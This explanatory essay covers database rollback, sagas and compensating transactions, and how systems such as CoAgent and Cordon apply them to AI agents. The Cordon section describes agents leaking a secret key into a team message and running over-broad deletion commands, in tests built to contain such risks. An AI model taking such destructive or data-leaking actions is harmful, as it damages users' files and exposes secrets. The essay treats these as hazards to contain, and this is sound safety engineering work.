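A *transaction* is a group of operations that a database treats as one unit. To move 50 from one account to another, a program subtracts 50 from the first account, adds 50 to the second and then *commits*, which makes both changes permanent. If something goes wrong before the commit, the database *rolls back* the transaction, and neither change remains. In *Recovery algorithms for database systems*, Bernstein, Goodman and Hadzilacos describe the aim as a database that contains only updates from transactions that ran to completion.

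A database can roll back a transaction by writing saved old values over the new ones. This is safe only if no other transaction has used the data in the meantime, so the database locks the data until the transaction ends. The database can also roll back by running inverse operations, such as subtracting an amount it added. Other transactions can then change the same data before the first one ends, as long as their changes commute with the inverse, meaning that the result is the same in either order.

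Reading unfinished changes causes a further problem. If one transaction reads a value and the database then rolls back the transaction that wrote it, the database has to roll back the reader too, because the reader acted on a value that no longer exists. It may also have to roll back other transactions that read from the reader. To prevent these *cascading aborts*, most databases let transactions read only committed data.

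Locks therefore meet one condition of the chain argument, that nobody else changes the state between a step and its undo. Other transactions have to wait while the locks are held, which hardly matters for a few milliseconds but does matter if the process takes an hour.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Each short transaction commits by itself and releases its locks, so other transactions can run in between. Each also has a *compensating transaction* to make up for it if needed. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or the compensating transactions for the committed short transactions run in reverse order.

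Suppose an online shop charges a customer (T1), reserves the goods (T2) and books a courier (T3), and C1 and C2 are the compensations for the first two steps:

```
everything works:   T1  T2  T3
T3 fails:           T1  T2  C2  C1
```

T3 never committed, so the database rolls it back and it needs no compensating transaction. C2 then releases the goods, and C1 refunds the customer.

A saga ensures that all the undos run, in reverse order, but it gives up the guarantee that nobody else changes the state. Other customers can see that the stock has fallen and act on it before C2 puts the goods back.

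### A deposit, a payment and some interest

Suppose an account holds 100. One step of a saga deposits 50, and the customer then pays a shop 120. When a later step of the saga fails, the bank has to reverse the deposit.

```
100 --deposit 50--> 150 --pay 120--> 30
```

Subtracting 50 leaves −20. If the bank forbids negative balances, the database refuses the subtraction and the saga cannot complete its rollback.

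Restoring the saved balance of 100 erases the payment from the account, although the shop has received its 120. The account would also have held 100 without the deposit, because the bank would have refused the payment. But then the shop would not have been paid and the customer would have bought nothing, so restoring the balance alone does not recreate that outcome.

The reversal can also go wrong when nothing forbids it. Suppose the customer makes no payment, but the bank adds 10% interest between the deposit and its reversal:

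```
with the deposit:      100 --deposit 50--> 150 --interest--> 165 --subtract 50--> 115
without the deposit:   100 --interest--> 110
```

The extra 5 is the interest on the deposit. Subtracting 55 would give the correct balance of 110, but only after exactly one interest payment. After two, the bank would have to subtract 60.50. The reversal the bank could have written down at the time of the deposit, "subtract 50", is correct only until the first interest payment.

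### When compensation leaves the right result

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) give a precise test in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. Let S be the starting state, T the transaction to take back, C its compensation, and D the later transactions that depended on T because they read data it had changed.

```
what happened:     S --T--> --D--> --C--> result
comparison run:    S --D--> result
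```

The compensation passes if some run of D alone, starting from S, ends in the same state. One such run is enough because D may contain several transactions, which could have run in a different order if T had never happened.

They prove that the compensation passes if every operation in C commutes with every operation in D. The proof swaps C with D, as in selective undo, and then cancels T against C:

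```
T, D, C   =   T, C, D   =   D
```

The last step assumes that C exactly cancels T if nothing happens between them. Korth and colleagues require this of every compensation, except for actions that no program can take back, such as dispensing cash.

In the account example, T deposits 50 and C subtracts 50:

| Later transaction D | After T, D and C | After D alone | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 | 80 | 80 | Yes |
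| Add 10% interest | 115 | 110 | No |
| Pay 120, overdrafts allowed | −20 | −20 | Yes |
| Pay 120 only if the balance covers it | −20 | 100 | No |

In the last two rows, the database log contains the same entry for the payment, "subtract 120", which commutes with "subtract 50". The log does not record that in the last row the program first checked the balance and would not have made the payment without the deposit. Korth and colleagues therefore model a transaction as a program that may behave differently in different states. The proof also relies on this, because D has to carry out the same operations without T as with it.

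AI agents are a hard case for the same reason. An agent's log lists the calls it made, but it might have made different ones if an earlier result had been missing. Even if every logged call commutes with the compensation, the outcome may differ from what the agent would have produced without the compensated step.

Many applications can tolerate a small difference, so Korth and colleagues define a weaker test in which the two results only have to stand in a chosen relation. For example, a bank might require that if no balance is negative after the comparison run, none is negative after the compensated run. The interest case passes, since 110 and 115 are both positive, but the conditional payment still fails because it turns 100 into −20. If no other transaction runs during T or C, the same swap proves this weaker result, and C and D need to commute only as far as the chosen relation requires.

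Sometimes nobody wants to undo every effect of a transaction. When a customer returns a product, the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop may refund the money or give store credit, and it may keep the supplier's order because it expects to sell the goods anyway. These choices don't follow from the sale by any general rule, so someone has to write the compensating transaction specifically for that business.

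### When a compensation fails

A forward transaction can abort because the database can roll it back, but if a compensation aborts, the saga can neither finish nor be undone. Korth and colleagues therefore do not let a compensation abort once it has started. After a crash, the system must resume or retry it.

Retrying a compensation can apply it twice. If the database subtracts 50 and crashes before it records that the compensation is complete, a second attempt subtracts another 50. One remedy is to give each compensation a unique number and have the database ignore any compensation whose number it has already processed.

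Retrying a compensation doesn't help if a rule forbids it. A bank that bans negative balances must make an exception, take the remaining 30 and record a debt of 20, or hand the case to a person. It could have avoided this choice by holding the deposit until the saga finished. The payment of 120 would then have failed immediately, but so would any legitimate payment that needed the deposited money.

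A more selective hold could delay the interest. *Serialisable Multi-Level Transaction Control* (Börger, Schewe and Wang, 2017) uses locks that depend on the operation. While one transaction has a "plus-lock" on a number, others can add to it or subtract from it but must wait to multiply it. If the bank kept such a lock on the account until the saga ended, the interest would have to wait, and subtracting 50 would remain the right reversal. The lock would not stop the payment of 120, though, and keeping it for the whole saga would bring back some of the waiting that sagas were meant to avoid. Börger and colleagues also point out that a system that allows such overlapping updates must have inverse operations, since restoring an old value would erase other transactions' updates.

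Reading data while a compensation is running can cause problems. If reversing a transfer takes two operations, someone who adds up both balances after the first operation but before the second will find money missing or counted twice. Korth and colleagues require that other transactions see only the state before or after the compensation.

Some steps, such as dispensing cash from a machine, have no compensation, so a saga should run them after every step that might fail. Once the machine has paid out, the saga can finish only by retrying the remaining steps until they work.

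### Few agent systems can roll back

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works (about 6%), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from errors in stored information succeeded or what resources it took.

The survey describes these counts as estimates for the works it coded, not a census. Most of the searches were for topics such as rollback, deletion and permissions, so they probably did not cause the shortage. But the survey covers agents whose stored state lasts from one session to the next, so the 6% figure does not apply to AI agents in general.

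SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies sagas to agents that carry out multi-stage plans. According to *CoAgent*, SagaLLM adds compensations to a sequence of planning steps but has no mechanism to guarantee that agents working at the same time get a result they could have reached by taking turns.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) constructs an example from SagaLLM's travel-booking scenario. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th. An ordinary saga runs its compensations when a step fails, but here every step has succeeded, so something else has to detect that the booking is for the wrong date.

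Khan also notes that database recovery assumes the system can undo effects, which is false for an email or a payment. Two designs from 2026 delay such actions for this reason. CoAgent makes them wait for other agents, while Cordon makes them wait until the agent's own task ends.

### CoAgent: undo and redo in a fixed order

*CoAgent* describes a run on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs and manages software services. One agent had to repair every service that was using a faulty software version. Another had to set up a test copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the right version.

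CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and is designed to produce the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. The agents still work simultaneously, and their changes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent changes an object after later-ranked agents have already changed it, CoAgent can undo their changes, apply the earlier-ranked agent's change, and then redo theirs.

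Suppose the agent ranked first adds 10% interest to the account and the agent ranked second deposits 50, but the second agent is faster:

```
no coordination:   100 --deposit--> 150 --interest--> 165
CoAgent:           100 --deposit--> 150 --undo deposit--> 100
                       --interest--> 110 --deposit--> 160
```

The result is 160, as the rank order requires. The deposit and the interest do not commute, but this causes no error because CoAgent never runs the deposit's undo after the interest. It goes back to the point where the late change belongs and continues from there.

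An agent may also have *read* a value that has since changed. CoAgent then sends the later-ranked agent a message with the new value, and that agent's language model decides whether the change matters and which of the agent's own steps to repair. In the Kubernetes example, the second agent learned that the version had changed and corrected one setting on its copy. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after the change, while starting again would have taken about 29 seconds.

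All this requires an undo for each change, so each CoAgent tool comes with an undo script and, before acting, saves what the script will need. Tools for sending email or making payments have no undo, so CoAgent does not run them until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. An agent ranked tenth may have to wait for nine others to commit before it can send a message.

The main test used ten pairs of office and cloud-repair tasks, with ten runs of each pair. The researchers designed the second task in each pair to clash with the first. The table compares each method with running the two agents one after the other:

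| Method | Speed | Tokens | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of runs were correct |
| Lock data until the agent finishes | 1.04× | More | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a message in 5 of 100 runs |

In a *deadlock*, two agents each wait for data that the other has locked, and one of them has to start again. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they read, and therefore lock, a lot of data before they change anything.

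The older methods may do better on ordinary work, where conflicts are rarer. Khan tested a method that checks for conflicting changes before it commits and found almost no overhead, apart from about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with one model and 2.3 times with another. The two papers used different tasks and models, so their figures do not contradict each other, but CoAgent's advantage comes from tests designed to produce conflicts.

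CoAgent's proof that the result matches the rank order also assumes that agents judge every message correctly. The five failed runs broke that assumption.

The undo is also temporary. CoAgent deletes the material it saved for the undo when an agent's session commits, because no earlier-ranked agent can force a change of order after that point. A user who finds a mistake later needs another way to reverse it.

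### Cordon: nothing leaves until the task is complete

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's whole task provisional. The agent edits files in a *shadow* copy that only it can see. Cordon holds emails, messages and other calls to outside services in an *outbox*. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one.

When the task is complete, Cordon checks all of this together. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changed files into the real workspace and sends the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

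This addresses the problem of the confidential sales file. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to a team channel. Each call looks normal, but Cordon can trace the message back to the logs before anyone receives it. The trace works even if the summary omits the key's exact text, but Cordon then treats the message as derived from a secret whether or not it reveals one.

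Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a built-in risk, such as a cleanup command that deletes far too many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon blocked it in every case, while checks modelled on existing defences blocked it in 14, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

The perfect score is limited evidence of Cordon's effectiveness because the researchers built the workflows around the types of risk Cordon is meant to catch, and the rules Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation. The researchers also compared Cordon with their own versions of other approaches, not the actual products. The test does support the narrower claim that checking one call or one message at a time misses violations that depend on several steps.

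In 15 trials, Cordon rolled back local files in a median of about 4 milliseconds and left no differences from their earlier state, and the agent could continue its task every time. Two Git commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences because they did not affect files that Git was not tracking, and the agent could never continue. Adding a cleanup command fixed most of this, but three of the 15 trials still failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

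The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request, about 23% longer, and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected the risky ones. Token use fell by about a quarter, partly because Cordon cut some risky runs short. All these tasks contained a risk, so the figures do not measure how much time Cordon adds to a harmless task. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

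Waiting until the end has a drawback that these timings don't measure. An agent may need the reply to an email, or the confirmation number of a flight, before it can take the next step, but no reply will come while the request is still in the outbox. Someone would have to split the task in two and let the first part commit. Cordon could then no longer roll that part back automatically, and the task would be a saga again. A seat or a price may also disappear while the booking waits.

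Even when a task is complete, Cordon does not release its effects as a single unit. If it sends two messages and the second fails, it cannot recall the first. It records what it has sent so that it does not send anything twice after a crash, and it leaves any other repair to compensation or to a person.

### What the tool's author still has to get right

The two systems restore different conditions of the chain argument:

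| Condition | CoAgent | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| The undo fits the actual state | Saves what the undo needs just before each change | Needs no separate undo for each file change, since it discards the shadow copy |
| Nobody else interferes | Coordinates agents that use its registered tools | Keeps unfinished changes out of the shared workspace |
| Undos run in a safe order | Undoes later-ranked agents' changes first | Discards all the local changes together |
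| Undos stay available | Until the agent's session commits | Until the task commits |
| Undos are exact | Depends on each tool's undo script | Yes for the files it controls, no for messages already sent |
| The state includes everything that matters | Depends on what each tool declares | Depends on what each tool declares |

The last row describes the weakest part of both designs. CoAgent requires a tool's builder to list everything the tool reads and changes, but a single command on a live cluster can affect much more than the object it names. Cordon needs a similar description of each tool's reads, writes and outside effects. It blocks tools without one, or records that their effects go beyond what it can undo.

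Agents also learn things by routes that the tools do not report. *CoAgent* cites S-Bus, a system that tried to infer what agents had read from their network traffic. On one set of coding tasks, 74% of the reads did not appear in that traffic. If an agent acts on a value it read and CoAgent did not detect the read, CoAgent will not notify the agent when the value changes.

Writing tools whose changes can be undone takes a lot of work by hand, so CoAgent has a second agent that builds them on request and may read the system but not change it. Over 71 cloud-maintenance tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them could make changes, and each of those had a runnable undo script. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents that could type any command, and took 20% less time. The improvement came mostly from having a good list of things to check, so it is not evidence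 that the undo scripts were correct.

An undo script can run without an error and still not restore everything. On Amazon's EC2, for example, changing a server back to its old size does not restore settings that a restart overwrote. CoAgent would run this undo in the right place and at the right time, treat the server as restored, and then redo the other agents' work on a server with the wrong settings. To catch this, the tool's developer would have to compare the whole server before the change and after the undo, including settings nobody meant to change.
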